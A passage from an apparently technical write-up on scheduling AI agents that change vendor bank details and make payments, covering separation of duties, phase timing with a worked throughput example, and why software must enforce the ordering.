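The orchestrator can also separate the two types of action in time. It runs all the bank detail changes, waits until they are in the history, and then starts the payments. The payments can run in parallel, and each one is checked against a history that contains all the changes. The rule still forbids an agent from paying a vendor whose details it has just changed, so another principal has to make those payments.

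Running changes and payments in separate phases can add little time. Suppose eight workers carry out 40 changes and 400 payments, each taking 400 ms. The changes take 2 seconds and the payments 20, for a total of 22 seconds, the same as if the workers had mixed the two. Running all 440 calls one at a time would take 176 seconds.

Throughput falls further when a single call is slow. If one change waits two days for a manager, all 400 payments wait too, including those to unrelated vendors. The orchestrator could postpone that change to a later run, but then V17's new account number would arrive late. Urgent payments also have to wait for the changes to finish. An agent that finds a wrong account number during the payments can't correct it until the next round of changes.

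Software has to enforce the order, because a model may not keep to it. Khan tested a workflow in which a planner and an executor were supposed to work strictly in sequence. In one of 100 sessions, an agent still used outdated data, probably because it had reread the data at the wrong time. Enforcing the order within one run also doesn't protect against other runs. Run 9 could be making payments while run 8 is still changing bank details, so the company would need a shared schedule, such as changes only in the morning and payments only in the afternoon.
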